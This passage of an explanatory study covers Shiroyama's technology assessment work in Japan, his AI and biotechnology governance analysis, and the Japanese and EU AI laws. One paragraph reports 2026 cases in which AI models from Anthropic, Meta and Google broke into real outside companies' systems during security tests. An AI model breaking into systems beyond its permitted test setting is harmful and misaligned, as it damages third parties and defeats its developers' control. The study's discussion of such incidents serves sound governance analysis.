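The second objection was serious, because a list of possible harms that omits their likelihoods can frighten people without informing them. But the team could have published the report with the reviewer's criticism attached. Withholding it in effect gave one expert a veto, and local officials had to decide about subsidies without the report. Shiroyama's report does not settle how far assessors should defer to reviewers. A permanent body would need a rule on this before it took up its first controversial subject.

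Recruitment was another problem. In spring 2010 the project invited science and engineering graduate students and researchers around Tokyo to propose subjects, and offered to help those with the best proposals carry out an assessment. Nobody applied, and the project concluded that it had not shown young scientists what they would gain. It also noted that TA offered no clear career. Outsiders who did join put their main jobs first and often finished late. The report recommends teams of three to five people, because larger groups spent too much time on coordination, while pairs decided quickly but had trouble keeping the process fair and open. These findings somewhat weaken the case for third-generation TA, because a network depends heavily on people who have other jobs.

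The project team learned how to choose a subject, bring people together and get a report written, and it surveyed the medical participants about the method. It did not test whether the work changed any decisions by ministries, hospitals or companies. Two medical research projects asked to work with the team, which shows that some scientists found it useful. In his report, which is the project's self-evaluation, Shiroyama is satisfied with the results overall but admits that, outside food, nanotechnology was perhaps not the best subject for Japan at the time.

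### What an assessment should feed into

Risk management is the most direct use for a technology assessment (TA). Officials need to know who benefits, what the alternatives are and what other agencies are doing, but a risk assessment usually leaves these out. TA can supply such information. The carbon nanotube study, for example, found that agencies were evaluating the material within different frameworks, and compared them. It also discussed the business risk companies face when the government manages a hazard through guidelines.

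Shiroyama's later work suggests a larger use for TA, in managing the transition from one socio-technical system to another. A socio-technical system is a technology together with the rules, businesses and habits that have developed around it. Replacing petrol cars, for example, also means changing fuel stations, taxes, repair work and perhaps where people live. In *Transitions in Socio-Technical Systems*, Shiroyama (2023) complains that Japan defines its social goals too coarsely and makes too little effort to consult the people concerned. He also wants ministries to take responsibility for their part of a transition, and doubts that part-time programme directors can manage it. The article does not mention TA, but defining the problem with many stakeholders is close to what he wants TA to do.

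In a 2024 chapter, Shiroyama describes publicly funded innovation programmes as experiments in a niche, which matter in the long run only if they change the established system. He would set their goals through a more open process, make progress measurable and allow the goals to change. The goals of Japan's automated driving programme did change, from reducing accidents and improving digital maps, to also addressing the shortage of drivers, and later to mobility in general. Engineers started with a solution and gradually found more problems it could address. An early assessment could have started with people who cannot get to a hospital or a shop, and examined whether they needed a self-driving car, a better bus service or a clinic nearby.

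Such an assessment would also have to continue throughout the transition. Companies with a stake in the old system may try to slow the transition, and newcomers may try to shape it around their own product. Shiroyama wants both groups to take part without either controlling the programme. The assessors need independence for this too, since they may have to tell a successful newcomer that its technology has become the next obstacle.

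### A legal duty on developers

Nakayama (2024), in *先端科学技術政策におけるテクノロジー・アセスメントの法制度設計に関する一考察* (on a legal framework for technology assessment), proposes making assessment compulsory. The model is environmental assessment, which requires the developer of a large project to study its effects before going ahead. Parliament takes years to write a law for each new technology, and harm may be irreversible by then. A general duty to assess would give regulators information in the meantime.

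Under this plan, the organization that develops a technology would carry out and pay for the assessment, because it expects to profit and holds most of the data. The National Institute of Technology and Evaluation, a public testing body, would review the result, and the law would punish deliberate or grossly negligent failings. Members of the public could comment and suggest alternatives. The duty would cover all advanced technologies, with a short procedure, similar to one in American environmental law, to avoid holding up research. Nakayama also wants an "uncertainty assessment", a lasting record of what nobody yet knows. If a material later turned out to be harmful, officials could check the record to see which gaps in knowledge had mattered.

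The proposal handles two of Shiroyama's conditions well, because developers would have to fund the assessments and the findings would reach the officials who decide on permits. It handles framing much less well. A company assessing its own product has little reason to ask whether society needs it, and though penalties can deter false answers, they don't stop the company from asking too narrow a question. Nakayama acknowledges that environmental assessment in Japan usually treats the project as already decided, and the trade ministry's method in the 1970s had the same fault. The plan also doesn't define "advanced" technology, which companies would need to know to obey the law.

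The two approaches would work better together. Developers could be required to hand over data and record what they do not know, while an independent body chose the questions and compared the alternatives. That body would then have the information it needs, and the procedure would include a step at which officials had to consider its work.

### From a policy promise to a new institute

Shiroyama's project had its clearest success in government documents. It lobbied ministries, the Science Council and politicians, and got TA included in the Fourth Science and Technology Basic Plan of 2011. The Fifth Plan, of 2016, also had a clause on TA. Supporters could cite these clauses, but neither clause created a TA office.

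The project did lead to more modest arrangements. The University of Tokyo had set up a small TA research programme in 2010, and the National Institute for Materials Science took on a research function that could include assessments. In *Technology assessment and TA-like activities in Japan*, Shiroyama and Matsuo (2024) still find no formal TA institution in government, but they conclude that Japan is "entering the Third Generation of TA" because networks of universities and other bodies are developing the idea, often under the name of ELSI. Their examples include an assessment of AI and the work of RISTEX, the public funding body that had paid for Shiroyama's project.

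That conclusion fairly describes the activity, but it sets a low standard. Research on the ethics of a technology may be excellent and still cover only some of its social effects, which makes it TA-like by Shiroyama's own definition. The chapter also identifies two continuing problems, accumulating experience and training people. Both were already evident in 2010, when nobody answered the call for subjects, and a network without a permanent centre is poorly suited to solving either.

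The Seventh Basic Plan, which the cabinet adopted on 27 March 2026, does not use the term "technology assessment", but it calls for attention to ELSI from the earliest stage of research, people trained to handle it, and public dialogue about the "light and shadow" of technology. The plan presents ELSI largely as a way to help society accept the value of innovation, whereas TA also has to allow for the conclusion that a technology is not worth having or that something simpler would do.

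Under the plan, the Cabinet Office also intends to open a new institute during fiscal 2026, provisionally called the Critical Technology Strategy Institute. It will study trends in technology, the economy and security, and train analysts. The government wants a single organization to later provide this kind of analysis for economic security as a whole. Such an institute could have the regular funding and access to decision-makers that TA has lacked in Japan since the 1970s. However, it will focus on which technologies the country should develop and protect, much like the national technology strategy that interested Diet members in the late 1980s. The government also plans to use the institute's advice when reviewing which fields to favour, so the institute would need unusual freedom to report that favouring one of them was a mistake.

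## How he applies the framework to AI and biotechnology

In October 2016 Japan's communications ministry set up a council on "AI networking", its term for connecting AI systems to networks and to one another. Shiroyama chaired the council's subcommittee on impact and treated its work as technology assessment. He later examined AI and new biotechnologies together, asking what kinds of rules suit technologies that change quickly.

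### The ministry's assessment of AI

The subcommittee studied ten uses of AI, which Shiroyama listed in slides from March 2017: disaster response, vehicles, health, education and training, retail and logistics, manufacturing and maintenance, farming, lending, public infrastructure, and daily life. It assessed each use at two stages. In the first, each AI system works alone and helps its own user. In the second, the systems form a network and coordinate, which could greatly increase the benefits but also lets a fault in one system affect the rest.

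The subcommittee included new risks from AI and existing risks that AI would increase. It also included risks that AI would reduce, if an accident could still do a lot of damage. Self-driving cars might crash less often than human drivers, for example, but one software fault could affect thousands of cars at once.

Some effects do not fit neatly under either benefit or risk. In the manufacturing case, the need for fewer workers is listed as an impact of greater efficiency, not as a risk. Shiroyama uses job losses as his example of an effect that is both good and bad, since the employer saves money and the worker loses a wage.

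He also warned that the results depend on how the subject is framed. British and European parliamentary assessors had treated AI mainly as a question about work, while the White House had looked at the future of AI in general. His own subcommittee took most of its ten uses of AI from lists by Stanford University, a Cabinet Office panel and a Japanese industry group. This saved time, which mattered because the subcommittee's results had to feed into draft guidelines for AI developers by that summer. But it left less room to ask what the lists had missed.

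### Disaster response

The disaster case shows how the method worked. In the first stage, a victim's phone or wearable device sends location and health data to an AI system, which calls for rescue if the person's condition gets worse. Drones with cameras look for people who would be hard for rescuers to find. In the shelters, another system advises people on health and rebuilding. Rescuers can reach people sooner, and doctors may be able to stop an infection from spreading. But the first system may misjudge someone's condition and fail to call for help, the drones may stop working if the network goes down or is hacked, and the advice may harm someone if the system lacks an important fact about their health.

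In the second stage, the linked systems plan the whole operation as conditions change. They propose where to send rescue teams, which routes ambulances and supply trucks should take, and how to divide supplies among shelters. If officials have delegated these decisions, the systems also carry them out.

The most serious new risk is that the network will leave out people who do not use AI, or give them unfairly low priority. Suppose an earthquake traps 100 people in each of two districts. In one, 80 carry a device the network can read, while in the other, where the population is older, only 20 do. A network that sends rescue teams in proportion to the signals it receives will send four times as many to the first district, although both need the same help. The subcommittee also worried that some systems would request too much for their own users and make the overall plan worse, and that a few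 bad decisions would destroy public trust.

It proposed that officials decide how much prediction error they can tolerate, and which decisions they will delegate to AI and under what conditions. Developers would agree on common interfaces so that their systems could work together. The organizations involved would talk regularly in normal times and have a separate arrangement for communicating in an emergency.

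These are sensible measures against inaccurate predictions and incompatible systems, but none of them directly protects people without devices. The conditions on delegation could protect them if, for instance, they required officials to keep some rescue teams outside the network and send them to places with few signals, but Shiroyama's slides do not include such a rule.

### What "loss of control" meant

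The subcommittee considered three risks common to all linked systems: hacking, faults that nobody can explain, and loss of control. It used "loss of control" to mean that an attack or malfunction makes an AI system hard to control, and the whole network then stops working properly. For example, a fault in the system that tracks hospital beds might leave ambulances with nowhere to go.

People who worry about advanced AI often use the phrase for a different danger, an AI that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Such an AI can be working well and not under attack, so backups and better security do little about it, though they help against the kind of failure the subcommittee discusses. The closest example in the slides is a system that demands too much on behalf of its user, such as one that pushes a particular patient to the front of the queue. But that system is doing what its user wants,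 and the problem is a conflict between users.

Because the three risks applied everywhere, the subcommittee left them out of the individual cases. This avoided repetition, but the disaster case therefore did not examine the collapse of the whole rescue network just after an earthquake, when people would depend on it most.

### His verdict on the exercise

In *AI and Technology Assessment Framework, Institutions and Experimental Attempts*, Shiroyama (2018) credits the exercise with keeping some distance from both the development and use of AI, and with covering more than other organizations' assessments did. He was judging work he had led, but the ten uses support his claim about coverage. His claim about distance is weaker because, by his own account, the communications ministry is one of the ministries that mostly want to put research to use.

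He thought the exercise identified two important issues. One is the transition period when some people use AI and others do not, as in the disaster case. The other is the relationship between developers and the users who supply data to train a system. If a hospital trains a diagnostic tool on its own patients' records and a doctor relies on a wrong answer, the developer, the hospital and the doctor have all contributed to the mistake.

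In a talk the same year, *「Society 5.0」と人文学・社会科学の役割* (on the role of the humanities and social sciences), Shiroyama (2018) doubted that delegating decisions to machines was a wholly new problem, because organizations have always delegated decisions to people, who also do unexpected things and whose explanations are not always reliable. The law already holds companies responsible although they are not human, and insurance can compensate victims. But he accepted that when so many parties are involved, nobody may end up responsible. Later interviews in Ogawa (2024), *AI 規制に対する日本の事業者と市民の考え方に関する調査から考える今後の展望* (on what Japanese businesses and citizens think about AI regulation), support this concern. Five of the 13 companies interviewed described supply chains so divided that responsibility had become unclear.

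The assessment also had a way to influence decisions, which Shiroyama had found missing in the 1970s. The council published draft guidelines for AI developers in July 2017, and its chair, Osamu Sudo, reports that many national delegates praised the work at OECD and UNESCO meetings. The OECD adopted its own AI principles in May 2019. However, Hirano (2025) recounts in *AI法案とAI制度研究会* (on Japan's AI bill) that Japan's communications minister had handed out eight draft principles at a G7 meeting in April 2016, before the assessment. The ten use cases could test and refine such principles, but the decision to have them had already been made.

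### Five problems with emerging technologies

In a 2023 working paper, *新興技術ガバナンスの構造* (on the structure of emerging technology governance), Shiroyama compares AI with biotechnologies such as genome editing, which changes DNA at a chosen point. He identifies five problems:

- the technologies develop faster than governments can respond;
- their uses spread, and AI spreads into many fields at the same time;
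- people's concerns widen from safety to matters such as human rights, fairness, security and the climate;
- governments and companies have agreed on principles but still have to put them into practice;
- the technologies converge, so that progress in one speeds up another.

To address the widening concerns, he proposes bringing in people from many fields. He contrasts this with the Asilomar conference of 1975, where about 140 people, mostly biologists, agreed on how to contain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined together from different sources). A year later, the US National Institutes of Health turned the agreement into guidelines and made them a condition of funding. This was quick and effective, but critics pointed out that the meeting had considered a narrow range of risks and had included few Europeans, nobody from developing countries and no social scientists.

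Shiroyama offers no separate answer to the last problem. AI that helps chemists find medicines can also help someone design a weapon, and he treats this mainly as a reason speed matters even more. But convergence also raises the question of who is in charge, since such a system could concern an AI regulator, a medicines regulator and the people who work to prevent biological weapons.

### Acting before the effects are clear

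Governments cannot solve the problem of speed just by trying harder to predict the future. Shiroyama refers to a dilemma that David Collingridge described in 1980. While a technology is new, society can still control it but does not know what its effects will be. By the time the effects are clear, control has become difficult. If only two companies used a program to select job applicants, for example, a regulator could easily have it changed but would have little evidence about whom it wrongly rejects. Ten years later there may be plenty of evidence, but thousands of companies may have closed their recruitment departments and come to rely on the program.

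Shiroyama wants society to detect problems with a technology as early as possible and be able to change how people use it in response. One of his examples is iGEM, a yearly competition in synthetic biology, the engineering of living things. It had no policy on gene drives, genetic changes designed to spread through a wild population, until a team from the University of Minnesota proposed one. iGEM's safety committee consulted students and others, published a policy in February 2017 and revised it in May 2019. This is a good model for learning quickly, but iGEM could decide who entered its competition, while a government has much less control over a technology that companies are already selling.

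The need to adjust is also his main argument for soft law, meaning guidelines and principles without legal force. Officials can write soft law quickly and change it easily. It is also less likely to hold back innovation, and negotiating it may build trust among the participants. He acknowledges that soft law is hard to enforce, that the process of making it may lack legitimacy or transparency, and that companies cannot easily predict what it will require next.

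These weaknesses matter most in the later stage of a technology's development described by Collingridge's dilemma. Early on, a developer may follow a guideline because changing the product is cheap. Once the product is making a lot of money, the developer has a strong reason to ignore the guideline, and a government may need binding rules, or hard law. Shiroyama observes that governments combine soft and hard law in practice, and he does not propose relying on soft law alone, but his paper does not identify when a guideline should become a law.

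Soft law also gives companies a large part in deciding the rules. In a 2024 report, Shiroyama accepts this because governments alone cannot know enough about fast-moving technologies. To keep a few companies from capturing the regulator, he asks for "responsible lobbying", in which companies share information openly and consider the public interest. But a company that lobbies responsibly may lose out to one that does not, so responsible lobbying too may need some enforcement.

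### Rules for a field and rules for a technology

Most regulation is vertical, covering one field of use such as food, medicine or transport, while horizontal regulation covers one technology across all its uses. Shiroyama's main comparison is GM food. In 1986 the United States decided to regulate GM products under its existing laws, reasoning that the technique itself carries no special risk. The European Union regulated the process instead. The European Commission's research department had supported the American approach, but the environment department won the argument, and a 1990 directive covered GM organisms whatever their use.

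Genome editing sharpened the difference between the product and process approaches. If a breeder deletes a few letters of a tomato's DNA, the same change could also have arisen through ordinary breeding. Regulators using the product approach ask whether the tomato itself is different in a way that matters, while those using the process approach apply the GM rules because the technique was used. In 2018 the European Court of Justice ruled that genome-edited crops count as GM.

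Japan exempts genome-edited food from its GM rules if the risk is no higher than with conventional breeding. Developers consult the authorities beforehand, and the public can see information about the products. The government therefore learns about the technology while it is still new, without having to approve every product. In *Governance issues for the Reconstruction of the Science and Technology Policy System*, Matsuo and Shiroyama (2022) suggest that this compromise may help rules keep pace with technology.

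For AI, Shiroyama favours combining binding rules in fields where safety is crucial with soft rules that apply across all fields. The binding rules already exist, so he considers keeping the general rules soft a realistic way to avoid too much conflict between the two. For instance, an AI system that reads X-rays has to satisfy the law on medical devices. If a binding AI law required different tests, the developer might have to test the system twice, whereas a guideline can leave the details to the medical regulator.

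This works well for X-rays, but it leaves a gap where no strong vertical regulator exists. Hirano's examples come from the United States. One recruitment tool treated the name Jared and having played high-school lacrosse as signs of a good employee. Michigan's unemployment agency used a fraud-detection system that was wrong 93 per cent of the time. Nobody approves recruitment software or benefit systems the way regulators approve medicines, so a horizontal guideline may be the main safeguard, and the people it is supposed to protect cannot enforce it.

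Shiroyama partly anticipates this at the end of the paper, where he suggests that horizontal rules are becoming more important because AI is turning into infrastructure that all of society shares. But if AI governance relies more on these rules, it matters more that they are soft.

### Reporting, audits and training

Shiroyama discusses three ways to turn principles into practice. The first is to share information, especially about incidents. When he wrote, the OECD was designing a system in which companies would report AI incidents voluntarily. The argument for making it voluntary was that a legal duty might discourage companies from reporting "near misses", in which something went wrong but did no harm. Shiroyama doubts whether a voluntary system will work. In biotechnology, a detailed report might also help someone make a weapon, so he thinks there may be a case for sharing less.

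The incidents that came to light in 2026 give some support to both sides. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which the company's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, which is the kind of detail other developers can learn from. Meta and Google also confirmed break-ins by their models, according to *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, 2026). Companies do sometimes admit to embarrassing failures, then, but the victims of a break-in may discover it themselves, which gives a company a reason to speak first. These cases are therefore weak evidence about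 whether companies would report near misses that nobody outside could detect, which are what the voluntary system is meant to collect.

Audits could help uncover what a company has not reported. Shiroyama divides auditing into checking what an organization does and certifying it on that basis. He finds that people disagree about almost everything else, including whether to model AI audits on financial audits or product quality checks, whether auditors should come from outside the organization, and whether ethics, security and human rights in the supply chain each need their own audit. For biotechnology, he considers the system inspectors use to track nuclear material. It is an imperfect model because inspectors can weigh uranium, but a vaccine laboratory may differ from a weapons laboratory mainly in what its staff intend to do.

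That is one reason for his third method, education and training. Codes of conduct, prizes and competitions such as iGEM can help young scientists learn to think about misuse before they have a career to protect. These methods probably influence well-meaning people more than those with bad intentions.

### What Japan and the European Union did next

Japan has largely kept to the arrangement that Shiroyama described. Its AI law came fully into force on 1 September 2025. According to One Asia Lawyers' *日本の AI 法制* (2026, on Japan's AI legislation), only one of the law's 28 articles really addresses companies, and the law has no penalties. Under that article as worded in the bill, businesses were to make active use of AI and cooperate with government policy. So although the law is horizontal and hard in form, it works much like soft law. Most of the practical guidance is in a government guideline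 of December 2025 and separate guidelines for businesses.

The business guidelines show the advantage of speed. The government first issued them in April 2024 and published version 1.2 in March 2026. The draft of that version added a definition of AI agents, systems that act to achieve a particular goal, according to the Digital Agency's *我が国及び諸外国における生成AIに係る動向* (2026) (on developments in generative AI in Japan and abroad).

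The European Union's AI Act shows how slow hard law can be. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, and it was still a proposal when Shiroyama wrote his paper. The EU adopted it in May 2024, with bans on some uses and strict duties for high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment in July 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. Even the earlier date is more than six and a half years after the proposal. But the same amendment banned apps that make fake nude images, starting on 2 December 2026. A legislature can act quickly when the harm is obvious and few people defend the product, so the delay is not simply a result of using hard law.

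It is harder to say whether Japan's approach protects people. NBR's *Japan's Hybrid Approach to AI Governance* argues that outsiders are wrong to call it "hands-off", and the binding rules in fields such as medicine support this argument. But CSIS's *Japan's Agile AI Governance in Action* reports that Japan is rapidly reforming existing rules in many fields so that they do not hold back AI. Some of these rules may be out of date, but Shiroyama's division of labour depends on strong vertical rules. If the government weakens them, the soft horizontal rules will have to provide more of the protection.

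Ogawa's research suggests that Japan could go further without much resistance. Seven of the 13 companies favoured rules in proportion to risk, and Ogawa concludes that both businesses and citizens would accept binding rules where necessary. Six companies, however, worried that strict laws would hold back innovation. Several wanted guidelines specific enough that a company following them could be sure it had met its responsibilities, and the existing guidelines did not offer that assurance. The sample was small and consisted mostly of large electronics companies, one of which, NEC, supported the research. Still, the companies themselves complained about the unpredictability that Shiroyama lists as a weakness of soft law. Ogawa criticises Japan for using soft law in some areas that need hard law.

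The AI law does give the government a way to respond. The bill required the state to analyse cases in which misuse of AI had violated people's rights, and to give companies guidance based on what it found. In a July 2026 plan, the cabinet also promised to keep reviewing the rules, including the law itself. These measures are close to the early detection and feedback that Shiroyama recommends, although officials can analyse only the cases they hear about.

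Shiroyama still has a formal role in this work as a member of the communications ministry's study group on AI governance, according to the ministry's August 2026 membership list. The group belongs to the same council as his old subcommittee. He did not attend its meetings in December 2025 and February 2026, and his membership is not evidence that he supports the new law.
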